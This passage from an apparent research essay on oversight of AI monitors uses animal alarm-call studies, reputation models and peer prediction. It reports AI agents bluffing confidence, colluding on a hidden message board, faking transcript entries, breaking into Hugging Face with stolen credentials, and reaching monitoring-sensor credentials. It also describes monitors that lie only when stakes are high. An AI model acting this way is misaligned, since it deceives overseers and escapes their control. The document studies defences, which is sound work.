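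The agents' written reasoning did not help detect collusion. When the researchers altered the model's activations to move its pricing from nearly competitive to strongly collusive, none of the seven AI judges that read the reasoning could track the change. Two agents that regularly review each other's work might likewise become lenient with each other without writing down an agreement. An overseer could check for this by having a new monitor judge the same work and seeing whether it flags more than the agent's usual reviewer. If the extra flags held up under audit, they would show that the usual reviewer was missing problems. The overseer could then check whether that reviewer missed as much in the work of agents that never review it in return.

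## How an overseer can check a warning and judge its source

An overseer who cannot redo a monitor's work can still check whether that monitor has been right before. Animals often have little besides a caller's record to judge an alarm by. A bird that hears an alarm while feeding may not be able to see the predator, and waiting to see it could be fatal. But the bird can check afterwards whether there was a predator and remember which animal called.

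### Callers that lose their credit

Cheney and Seyfarth tested this on wild monkeys in *Assessment of Meaning and the Detection of Unreliable Signals by Vervet Monkeys* (1988). They repeatedly played a recording of one monkey's warning about a rival group when no rivals were near, and listeners soon stopped reacting. The listeners then also ignored a different-sounding call with much the same meaning from that monkey, but reacted when another monkey gave it. They had learned to distrust the caller, whereas the babblers that drongos rob had learned to distrust only a sound. But this distrust didn't extend to every call, since listeners still reacted to a monkey's eagle alarm after hearing its false leopard alarms.

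Whether that limit makes sense depends on why the caller was wrong. A monkey that mistakes bushes for leopards may still be good at spotting eagles, but a caller that lies for advantage could lie about anything. An overseer who finds that a monitor's flags about leaked data are false should therefore try to learn whether the monitor was mistaken or dishonest before relying on its flags about sabotage.

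In *The Squirrel That Cried Wolf*, Hare and Atkins (2001) played alarm calls from two callers to young Richardson's ground squirrels, and showed them a model predator with only one caller's alarms. The squirrels were later more watchful when they heard that caller than when they heard the other.

*The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* (Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley, 2019) reports a similar experiment on eight wild magpies in Western Australia, each from a different group. Each bird heard recorded alarms from two members of its own group, eight calls from each at 30-second intervals. A rubber snake on a fishing line moved in plain view during one caller's alarms and stayed hidden during the other's. After the first call, the magpies spent 72% of the next 30 seconds watching for danger if the snake was visible and 59% if it wasn't. After the eighth, the figures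 were 56% and 9%. Ten minutes later, each bird heard one more call from each caller, with no snake, and responded more to the caller whose earlier alarms had come with a visible snake.

The experiment used eight birds and only one recording of each caller, so it cannot show whether the magpies distrusted the caller or just that recording. The callers that lost credibility had not misled anyone. They had given their alarms naturally, and weeks later the researchers played the recordings at the wrong time. An overseer can similarly discredit an honest monitor by wrongly rejecting its flags.

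### Trusting a former partner

Siberian jays seem to judge some callers before being deceived by them. The jays live in family groups that defend a territory and the food stored on it. Neighbours sometimes intrude and give the alarm for a perched hawk when there is no hawk, which can drive the owners away from food. Cunha and Griesser played recordings of this alarm to breeding jays in northern Sweden while the birds fed alone on pig fat.

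Jays responded faster to alarms from former group members than to alarms from strangers or neighbours. Twelve jays heard the alarm of a bird that had lived in their group two to five years earlier and, on another day, that of a stranger from at least six kilometres away. They left the food after an average of 0.3 seconds for the former group member and 9.2 seconds for the stranger, and stayed away for about seven minutes and three minutes respectively. In a second experiment, with 28 pairs of neighbours, jays took about 20 seconds to leave after a neighbour's alarm and 15 after a stranger's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jays therefore do not trust every familiar voice, since they meet their neighbours about once a day. Nor do they distrust only birds that have deceived them, since they were also slow to respond to strangers.

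The jays had good reason to doubt their neighbours. Deceptive calls occurred about every fifth day, while a jay met a perched hawk only about once in eight and a half months. That is roughly 50 deceptive calls for every hawk, so by the threshold given earlier, fleeing at once is worthwhile only if ignoring a real hawk is more than 50 times as bad as fleeing for nothing. It may well be, and the jays did not ignore the alarms completely, since they left sooner than undisturbed birds, which fed for about 45 seconds. Deception can still work on families. In an earlier experiment, breeders feeding with young left immediately even when the caller was a stranger, perhaps because the young were still learning what the call meant.

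Cunha and Griesser suggest that jays trust birds they have cooperated with, because members of a group depend on one another and gain little by deceiving each other. Neither kinship nor the length of time two birds had lived together affected the response. But former group members sound more alike, so a jay may be responding to calls that resemble its own group's. The experiment also does not show whether the trust began with experience of honest calls.

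The overseer's equivalent of a group member would be a monitor that loses when the overseer loses. A developer's name or long service doesn't show that a monitor meets this condition. The jays' rule can also go out of date. The callers they trusted had moved to other territories and no longer shared the listeners' food. An overseer who trusts a new version of a monitor because the old one served well is similarly assuming that the grounds for trust still hold.

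### When a good name is worth keeping

A monitor may stay honest because a lie would damage its standing later. Suppose a false flag gains it *g* now. With probability *d* the overseer exposes the lie and stops trusting the monitor, which then loses *v* in every later period. The monitor values a benefit one period away at a fraction *δ* of the same benefit today, one two periods away at *δ*², and so on. Its future standing is therefore worth *δv* + *δ*²*v* + … = *δv*/(1 − *δ*), and honesty pays if

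*g* < *dδv*/(1 − *δ*).

If *g* is 5, *v* is 1 and *δ* is 0.9, good standing is worth 9, and the AI does better by being honest only when the overseer exposes more than about 56% of false flags. At 60%, the expected loss from lying is 5.4, which is more than *g*. At 50%, it is 4.5, which is less than *g*.

*d* is the chance that the overseer both audits a false flag and recognises it as false. An overseer who audits one flag in ten and recognises 60% of the false ones audited exposes only 6% of false flags, so the expected loss is 0.54. The monitor's standing would have to be more than nine times as valuable to deter the same lie.

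Mistaken audits further weaken the incentive to be honest, because an honest monitor may still lose the overseer's trust. Suppose the monitor raises a flag in every period, and the overseer audits every flag and permanently stops trusting the monitor after one rejection. If the audits reject 60% of false flags and 20% of true ones, a gain of about 1.3 is enough to make lying worthwhile, compared with 5.4 if they never rejected true flags. A weak overseer should therefore not discard a monitor after one rejected flag.

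The threat of exposure also deters a monitor less if it expects to be replaced soon. If the developer has a 10% chance of replacing the monitor in each period, whatever its record, the monitor should value the next period at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its future standing is then worth only about 4.3, so it would still gain from a lie worth 5 even if the lie were certain to be exposed. A monitor that knows it is in its last period has no future standing to lose, so exposure would not deter it at all.

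### Bluffs that look like bad luck

The reputation condition assumes that the overseer can tell a lie from an honest mistake. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study what happens when it can't. In their model, an AI agent knows how likely it is to succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. A user then either does the task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pays the agent a smaller fee to try, which it keeps even if it fails. The user doesn't know how honest or capable the agent is, and she finds out whether it can do the task only if she gives it the task.

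Arghal and colleagues prove that, over two rounds, honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium when the reports affect what the agent earns. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, since even tasks with a high chance of success sometimes fail. An agent facing a hard task could then claim high confidence and collect the fee without losing trust. In the reputation condition, complete trust reduces *d* to zero.

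How much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would keep trusting it after a failure, it always claims high confidence. If one failure would end her trust, an agent that cares enough about the next fee bluffs only some of the time, and does so more often the more she trusts it. An agent can also hide a good chance of success by reporting low confidence, but this benefits it only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

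The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on present fees, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances. It bluffed only 72% of the time where the theory predicted it always would, because it underestimated how readily the user would hire it and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

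On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model had to judge its own chance of being right. Outside the game, its confidence averaged 82% and it was right 73% of the time. The game's incentives doubled this 9-point gap. They also halved the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers, from about 29 percentage points to 14. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it.

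Arghal and colleagues calculated that the model's bluffing in the first experiment would deprive a trusting user of 68% of what they could gain from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss. Scepticism cannot recover the rest because the reports no longer contain that information. Changing what the agent is rewarded for could, but the user in this setup cannot do that.

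If an overseer audits only the flags a monitor is confident about, the monitor can protect its record by marking doubtful flags as minor, so that nobody learns whether they were right. Auditing a random sample of flags at every level of confidence prevents this.

### What a record belongs to

A vervet monkey can't escape a bad reputation by changing its identity, but a developer can copy a monitor a thousand times, update it overnight or replace it under the same name. The overseer therefore has to decide which past flags count as evidence about the monitor it has now.

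Copying makes a monitor's reliability easier to judge. If a thousand copies run the same model with the same instructions and tools, an audit of any one of them is evidence about all of them. This helps because the overseer needs to audit more flags when its audits are less accurate. Suppose 90% of one monitor's flags are true and 50% of another's. With perfect audits, the overseer can tell which monitor is which after auditing about 13 flags, with roughly a 5% chance of error. If audits reject 60% of false flags and 20% of true ones, it needs about 90.

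Each update to a monitor puts some of its earlier record in doubt. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident mentions an internal model from the same family as Astra, the company's next release, but with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. One model's record would be weak evidence about the other. Even an unchanged model can behave very differently in another setting. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, running models with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products sometimes reduced their tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking evaluation by a factor of more than 100. A record therefore covers a model together with its instructions and software, and an overseer who changes a monitor's instructions should audit it again before relying on the old results.

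The overseer also needs to know which system raised a flag. Agents on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board chose their own names, and one reused part of its predecessor's name. METR's investigators at first thought the shared part referred to a phase of a project. By 13 July, agents had published cryptographic keys under 19 of the names on the board, which let readers check from a message's signature that the holder of a key had written it. A signature can connect a flag to a record, but it doesn't show that the flag is true.

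A monitor that keeps no memory between sessions and gives no weight to what happens to later copies has a *δ* of zero, so the prospect of a bad reputation won't deter it from raising false flags. Its record is still useful as evidence, but the developer has to deter false flags through training.

### Small matters and large ones

Under the reputation condition, the monitor with 60% exposure is honest whenever a lie would gain it less than 5.4. If a lie would gain it only 1 in nearly every case, it can report truthfully for years and then lie about the one case worth 50, without having changed at all. *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), by the economist Joel Sobel, showed that a sender whose interests are opposed to the receiver's may tell the truth for a time to build the credibility it needs to deceive later.

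A clean record on small matters is good evidence of competence. A careless monitor whose flags are true 80% of the time has only about a 1% chance of getting 20 in a row right. But the record doesn't help the overseer distinguish an honest monitor from an opportunist that lies only when the gain is large, because both would produce the same 20 correct flags. A bad record is more informative, because a monitor that lies for a gain of 1 would presumably lie for a gain of 5 under the same conditions.

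The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence that how an AI system behaves in ordinary cases is a poor guide to how it behaves under pressure, though the incident involved cheating rather than false warnings. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, these made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents given more time to work were also more likely to use the board. Checking their behaviour on short, solvable tasks would have missed most of the problem.

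The overseer can stage cases in which the monitor would gain a lot by lying, as long as the cases look real. The overseer can also limit what the monitor could gain from a lie, for instance by never letting one monitor's flag alone decide whether a rival system is shut down.

### An analyst that shared a model with the suspects

The three investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to rely on an AI model they had particular reason to distrust. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. If a typical transcript were two million tokens long, a person reading at normal speed would need about 100 hours to read it and about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

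The investigators checked some of the model's work against facts they could establish in other ways. To find out whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 random messages from the board and had the model look for the action that wrote each one. It found 93 of the actions and the probable author of six more messages, which suggests that the agents in the transcripts wrote at least about 95% of the messages. The analysis agents had also helped estimate when each action took place. OpenAI supplied the true times for 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. The investigators also read many messages and selected passages themselves.

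An earlier check had exposed some of the analyst's misses. Working with a smaller set of transcripts, the analyst had identified who wrote three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and identified who wrote six.

The most serious problem the analyst is known to have missed was tampering. Some agents had learned to fake parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The analyst's first search for deception did not find this. After follow-up work revealed it, a targeted search found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. The fakes the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, so a subtler one would have been even harder to find.

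Other errors were more ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Summaries that took the side of the agents they described were more worrying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound more concerning than it was, since other agents on the board had approved it.

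METR found no specific case of the analyst lying, but could not rule out lying and was not confident that it would have noticed. Reading about agents that helped one another might have made the analyst more inclined to help them. The one-sided summaries don't establish that this happened, because a model may adopt the viewpoint of whatever it reads. A useful test would be to give the analyst records of a human hacker doing the same things. If it excused the hacker as readily, loyalty to other AI systems would be a poor explanation for the summaries.

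Some of the investigators' findings deserve more trust than others. A person could check the analyst's quotation of an agent's plan to break into a server by looking up the passage, but confirming its report that agents hardly ever thought about hiding from people would have required reading every transcript. The investigators could have better measured how much the analyst missed by adding transcripts in which they had planted tampering and counting how many it found.

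They judged that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analyst's errors. They also thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, which seems right. The unreliable analyst was still far more useful than none, because a person could check its best findings.

### The alert of 27 June

People can receive a true warning, confirm the facts, and still do nothing about the danger. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI's staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones are open. Staff traced it to the hacking evaluation. According to OpenAI, they also found that agents were using Artifactory, a store of software packages, as a message board and to move through the network. But the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not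 have to stop.

OpenAI does not explain the decision. Staff may have thought that agents in a hacking test would behave like hackers, which would have made a true alert look harmless. Axios reported that a month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. Different people had the relevant facts at different times, and none of them stopped the evaluation permanently.

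Stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had used. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board. To prevent the attack, staff would have had to treat the June alert as evidence about how these agents behaved, as well as about one faulty piece of software.

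In June, OpenAI's staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under OpenAI's current 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, they would have to show that the alert was false to keep the evaluation running. The June alert was true, so the rule would have helped, but only if somebody had classed a port sweep during a hacking test as that severe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when staff do not answer an alert, which would not have helped in June because staff did answer.

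Even an excellent monitor is limited by how the overseer responds to its flags. If a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and staff act on half of its true flags, they stop only 45% of bad runs. A wrong decision by the overseer can also make the monitor look less reliable. If OpenAI had filed the June alert as a false alarm because no action followed, a correct warning would have counted against the tool. An overseer should record whether a flag was true separately from whether anyone acted on it.

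### Evidence that a weaker overseer can check

Checking a problem is often much easier than finding it. A magpie that has missed a snake can still see it when an alarm prompts the bird to look. A warning helps a weaker overseer most when it gives the overseer something specific to look at or try.

| What the flag claims | How the overseer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a password to an outside address | Find the entry in a log that neither the agent nor the monitor could alter | Whether someone had authorised it |
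| A program no longer does what its documentation describes | Run an example, supplied by the monitor, on which the two differ | How much the difference matters |
| The agent has another company's credentials | Ask that company whether they are genuine | How the agent got them |
| The agent meant to deceive | Read the quoted reasoning in context | Whether that reasoning drove its actions |
| The other runs are clean | Add known bad runs and count how many the monitor finds | Problems unlike the added ones |

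Sun and colleagues built altered programs that still pass their tests, and these programs show how much a good example can help an overseer. If the monitor supplies the answer "four" where the reference answer is "4", and the program marks it correct, an overseer with no special skill can see that the program no longer requires an exact match. The monitor cannot fake this result if the program runs on the overseer's own computer.

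A matching detail in someone else's records can be just as easy to check. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same outside account. The companies could tell from these matches that they were probably investigating the same attack, without needing to understand all of it.

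Logs are useful only if the monitored system cannot change them. Agents in the incident could edit some logs on their own machines, but those edits did not change the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different route. Agents did affect the transcripts by faking the commands themselves. On 19 July, agents also gained access to 956 stored secrets. Axios reported that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. An overseer should keep its copy of a log where neither the agent nor the monitor can write to it. When a flag quotes a log entry, the overseer should also read the entries around it, since a true entry can mislead when read alone.

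Requiring evidence of this kind makes false flags easier to expose. In the earlier example, raising the share of false flags exposed from 50% to 60% was enough to make honesty the monitor's better strategy. But a strict requirement would also stop a monitor from reporting a real problem it could not prove. The overseer can treat an unproven flag as a reason to investigate, and leave it out of the monitor's record until an audit shows whether it was true.

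## Agreement among several monitors

When the overseer cannot check the evidence for a flag, it can see whether a second monitor raises the same flag. How much the second flag adds depends on how likely that monitor would have been to raise it if the first flag were false.

### Two flags out of three

In the example of 10,000 runs, 100 are bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones raises flags of which only 15% are true. Suppose the overseer uses three such monitors and acts only when at least two flag the same run. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one makes the same mistake by another no more likely. The chance that at least two wrongly flag a good run is then

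3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%,

and the chance that at least two flag a bad run is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 97%.

| The overseer acts when | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only monitor flags a run | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Any of three monitors flags it | 100 | 1,412 | 7% |
| At least two of three flag it | 97 | 72 | 58% |
| All three flag it | 73 | 1 | 98% |

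Requiring two flags reduces both kinds of error, which changing one monitor's threshold cannot do. But the 58% averages two very different groups. A run flagged by all three monitors is almost certainly bad, while a run flagged by only two has about a 26% chance of being bad. An overseer short of time should therefore start with the unanimous flags.

If the three monitors always err together, the second and third add nothing, and the overseer gets the same 90 true flags and 495 false ones as with one monitor. To model partly shared errors, suppose all three give the same verdict on a share *c* of runs, as if they were one monitor, and judge independently on the rest. Then *c* is also the correlation between any two monitors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

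| Correlation between errors | Bad runs flagged by at least two | Good runs flagged by at least two | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 72 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 96 | 156 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 94 | 241 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 93 | 326 | 22% |
| 1 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the number of false flags. Independent monitors seldom make the same rare mistake by chance, so a few runs that fool all of them can account for most of the remaining false flags.

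### Birds that respond to the number of callers

Some animals react more strongly to several callers than to one. In *Eavesdropping magpies respond to the number of heterospecifics giving alarm calls*, Igic, Ratnayake and colleagues (2019) lured 16 wild magpies in Canberra with cheese and played them the alarm calls of noisy miners, another bird species. Each magpie heard one miner on one day and two miners, from separate speakers, on another. The magpies took about 34 seconds longer to resume feeding after hearing two callers than after hearing one. Eight magpies fled after hearing two callers and four after hearing one, but this difference was not statistically significant. Great tits also give calls that gather birds to harass a predator, and *The number of Great Tit mobbers influences the mobbing response* reports that more birds of other species joined in when more great tits called.

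Neither result proves that the listeners used one caller to check another. More dangerous predators may prompt more birds to call, which would also justify a stronger response. In the magpie experiment, two callers also meant two calls, so the magpies may have responded to the extra call.

Igic and colleagues also tested whether two callers of different species are more convincing than two of the same species. The 24 magpies they tested responded about equally to both pairings. The researchers had good reason to expect the mixed pair to be more convincing, because a quarrel among rosellas might make several rosellas call but is unlikely to set off magpie-larks, so a predator is more likely when both species call. Magpie-larks and rosellas give these calls for many kinds of disturbance, and the magpies seldom fled from any of the calls, so a more specific alarm might have produced a different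 result.

### What a caller with separate interests offers

An animal's warning calls can be useful evidence to another species because the caller has no stake in how that species responds. In the model by Turner and colleagues, the caller warns its own species and neither gains nor loses when an eavesdropper responds, so it has no reason to deceive the eavesdropper or to protect it. The drongo is an exception because it steals food from the animals that respond to its calls.

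Another species' calls may also have little relevance to the listener. Suppose a bird gives 100 alarm calls. Twenty are for predators that hunt both species, 30 are for predators that hunt only the caller, and 50 are mistakes. Although half the calls warn of a real danger to the caller, only a fifth warn of one to the listener. Heeding the calls is worthwhile for the listener only if the benefit of an escape is more than four times the harm of a needless flight. The caller also has no reason to warn of predators that hunt only the listener.

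Turner and colleagues found that eavesdropping is most valuable to animals that are bad at spotting predators themselves. They cite an experiment in which magpies responded more strongly to alarm calls when a barrier blocked their view. Similarly, a weaker overseer has more to gain from an outside monitor than an overseer who can follow the work.

The overseer's equivalent of a caller of another species would be a monitor whose reward does not depend on what happens to the monitored system or on whether the overseer responds. Such a monitor has one less motive to mislead the overseer, but it may be looking for different problems. Suppose there are three kinds of misbehaviour, and each of three monitors catches 90% of a different kind but flags the other two kinds only 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags good runs. Requiring two of the three monitors to agree would catch about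 9% of the bad runs. Acting on any single flag would catch 91%, but would raise many more false alarms. The overseer should therefore require agreement only between monitors that look for the same thing.

### How similar AI models' mistakes are

Two monitors from different developers may still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). Simply counting how often two models agree would make any two accurate models look alike, because they agree whenever both are right. CAPA corrects for this:

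similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. They would both be wrong on 4% and would choose the same one of the three wrong options on a third of those, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

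CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. An older measure counted them as agreement, so two models that always gave different wrong answers would have scored as identical. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a near tie from a confident choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

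Even without favouritism, a judge that shares another model's mistake will mark it as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers as the key for marking others. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, because the errors they shared with it were marked correct, and underrated more accurate models. Likewise, a monitor that shares an agent's false belief that a command is harmless will let the command through. An overseer therefore needs monitors whose errors differ from the agent's as well as from each other's.

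More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of models. In one of their datasets, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

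Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, but later measurements point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. To express how much independent information a panel holds, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

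*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With *n* = 9 and *r* = 0.39, this is about 2.2. However many judges the panel added at the same correlation, it could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be disputable, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But on a separate test with clearer answers, the panel was again worth only about two judges. Judges from the same family were only slightly more alike than judges from different families, and the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike.

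*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

These experiments did not involve monitoring agents, so the correlation between monitors could be higher or lower. If it were 0.56 in the example of 10,000 runs, a second flag would raise the probability that a run is bad from 15% to only about 23%. A second flag from an independent monitor would raise it to about 77%.

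Hossain and colleagues found much more independence between strong and weak models. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models (models whose weights are public) had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while a majority of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). An overseer should therefore not choose monitors for their independence alone.

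The average correlation can also hide a serious weakness. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that judges biased towards a response's position on the page were wrong together more often. As the share of these cases rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the formula's estimate of the panel's worth rose from 3.4 judges to 6.0. Yet the panel's majority decisions became less accurate. Testing the panel on cases with known answers would reveal the drop in accuracy.

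Disagreement can be more useful than a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. Their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. If that model can cite the relevant statute, a person can look it up. Similarly, an overseer should read the evidence behind one monitor's warning before letting two monitors that raised no warning outvote it.

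### Rewarding a report without knowing the answer

All these measurements needed known correct answers. *Peer prediction* is a way to reward honest reports without them. It rewards a report for how much it helps to predict someone else's. Economists developed it for settings such as crowdsourcing, where many people answer the same question and nobody can check every answer.

There are three roles. The *source* is the participant whose report receives the score. The *target* is another participant who has reported on the same case. The *expert* estimates the probability of the target's report twice, once without seeing the source's report and once after seeing it. The source's score is

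log P(target's report | source's report) − log P(target's report).

The score is positive if the source's report made the target's actual report seem more likely, and negative if the source's report made it seem less likely. The expert doesn't need to know whether either report is true.

Suppose half of the runs are bad, and two monitors each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. Before seeing any report, the expert puts the chance that the second monitor flags a run at 50%. If the first monitor flags it, the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Using natural logarithms, the first monitor scores log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the second also flags the run and log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if it doesn't. Reporting that a run is good likewise scores 0.31 if the second monitor agrees and −0.45 if it doesn't.

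| What the first monitor does | Its average score |
|---|---|
| Reports its honest judgement | 0.07 |
| Flags every run | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of its judgement | −0.21 |

These figures assume that the second monitor is honest and that the expert takes the first monitor's reports at face value. If the expert learned that the first monitor flagged everything, it would ignore the flags, and that monitor would score 0.

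Simply rewarding agreement would be much worse where misbehaviour is rare. In the example of 10,000 runs, two honest monitors would agree on about 90% of runs, but a monitor that never flagged anything would agree with an honest one on about 94%. Peer prediction avoids this because it gives almost no credit for predicting a silence that the expert already expected. Two matching flags would score 1.13, while two matching silences would score less than 0.01.

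### A weak model that scores stronger ones

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models. Every model in a group answered the same question and took turns as source and target. A separate expert model first saw the source's and target's answers to three earlier questions, so that it could learn how the target tended to answer. It then estimated the probability of the target's full answer, including the reasoning, with and without seeing the source's answer.

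The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. They kept the correct answers out of the scoring and used them only to check the results.

In the training experiment, the researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of an ordinary AI judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

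Another set of experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues used experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and participants with 2 billion to 27 billion. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally identified deception better as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

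Qiu and colleagues explain the seemingly odd result that a weaker expert does better. An expert about as capable as the participants can work out much of the target's answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert depends on the source, so an honest source helps it a great deal and a deceptive one misleads it badly, which widens the gap between the two sources' scores.

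However, the pattern varies across pairs of models. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of them with a half-billion-parameter expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert. Yet with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copy of a much smaller model scored higher 81% of the time. The results support using a weak expert when no trustworthy strong one exists, but they don't establish that a smaller expert is always better. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a few questions with known answers.

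It is also easier to tell honest answers from deceptive ones than right answers from wrong ones. For the half-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. For the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter experts, it was slightly negative, meaning that wrong answers tended to score slightly higher. Qiu and colleagues reply that such correlations are always low when one variable has only two values, here right and wrong, and that average scores and average accuracy across fields had a correlation of 0.50. That explains why the correlations were small, but not why they were negative for the larger experts.

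### Coordination, silence and shared mistakes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all participants and experts share a *prior*, meaning they agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. They also prove an approximate version for participants whose priors differ within limits, if the groups of participants and experts are large and represent the range of views.

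These guarantees cover a single deceiver among honest participants, so they don't rule out collusion. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B with an expert of about the same size. A single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but when half or more of the group deceived, the deceivers scored better. A much smaller expert resisted two deceivers, but results with three were mixed. The researchers acknowledge that protection against collusion remains unsolved.

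Uninformative reporting can also be an equilibrium, as in cheap talk. If every other monitor always stays silent, their silence is already certain, so no report can help predict it. An honest monitor then scores 0, the same as a silent one. The proof that honesty can give the group higher scores doesn't show that training would move monitors out of this silent equilibrium.

Shared mistakes are a more basic problem, because the method rewards reports for being predictable and doesn't separately test whether they are true. Suppose two monitors both learn to flag every long run, half the runs are long, and length has nothing to do with misbehaviour. Each monitor's reports predict the other's perfectly, so each scores log(1/0.5) = 0.69, ten times the average for the honest monitors that were right 80% of the time. This can happen without collusion, since similar training could have taught both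 monitors the same shortcut.

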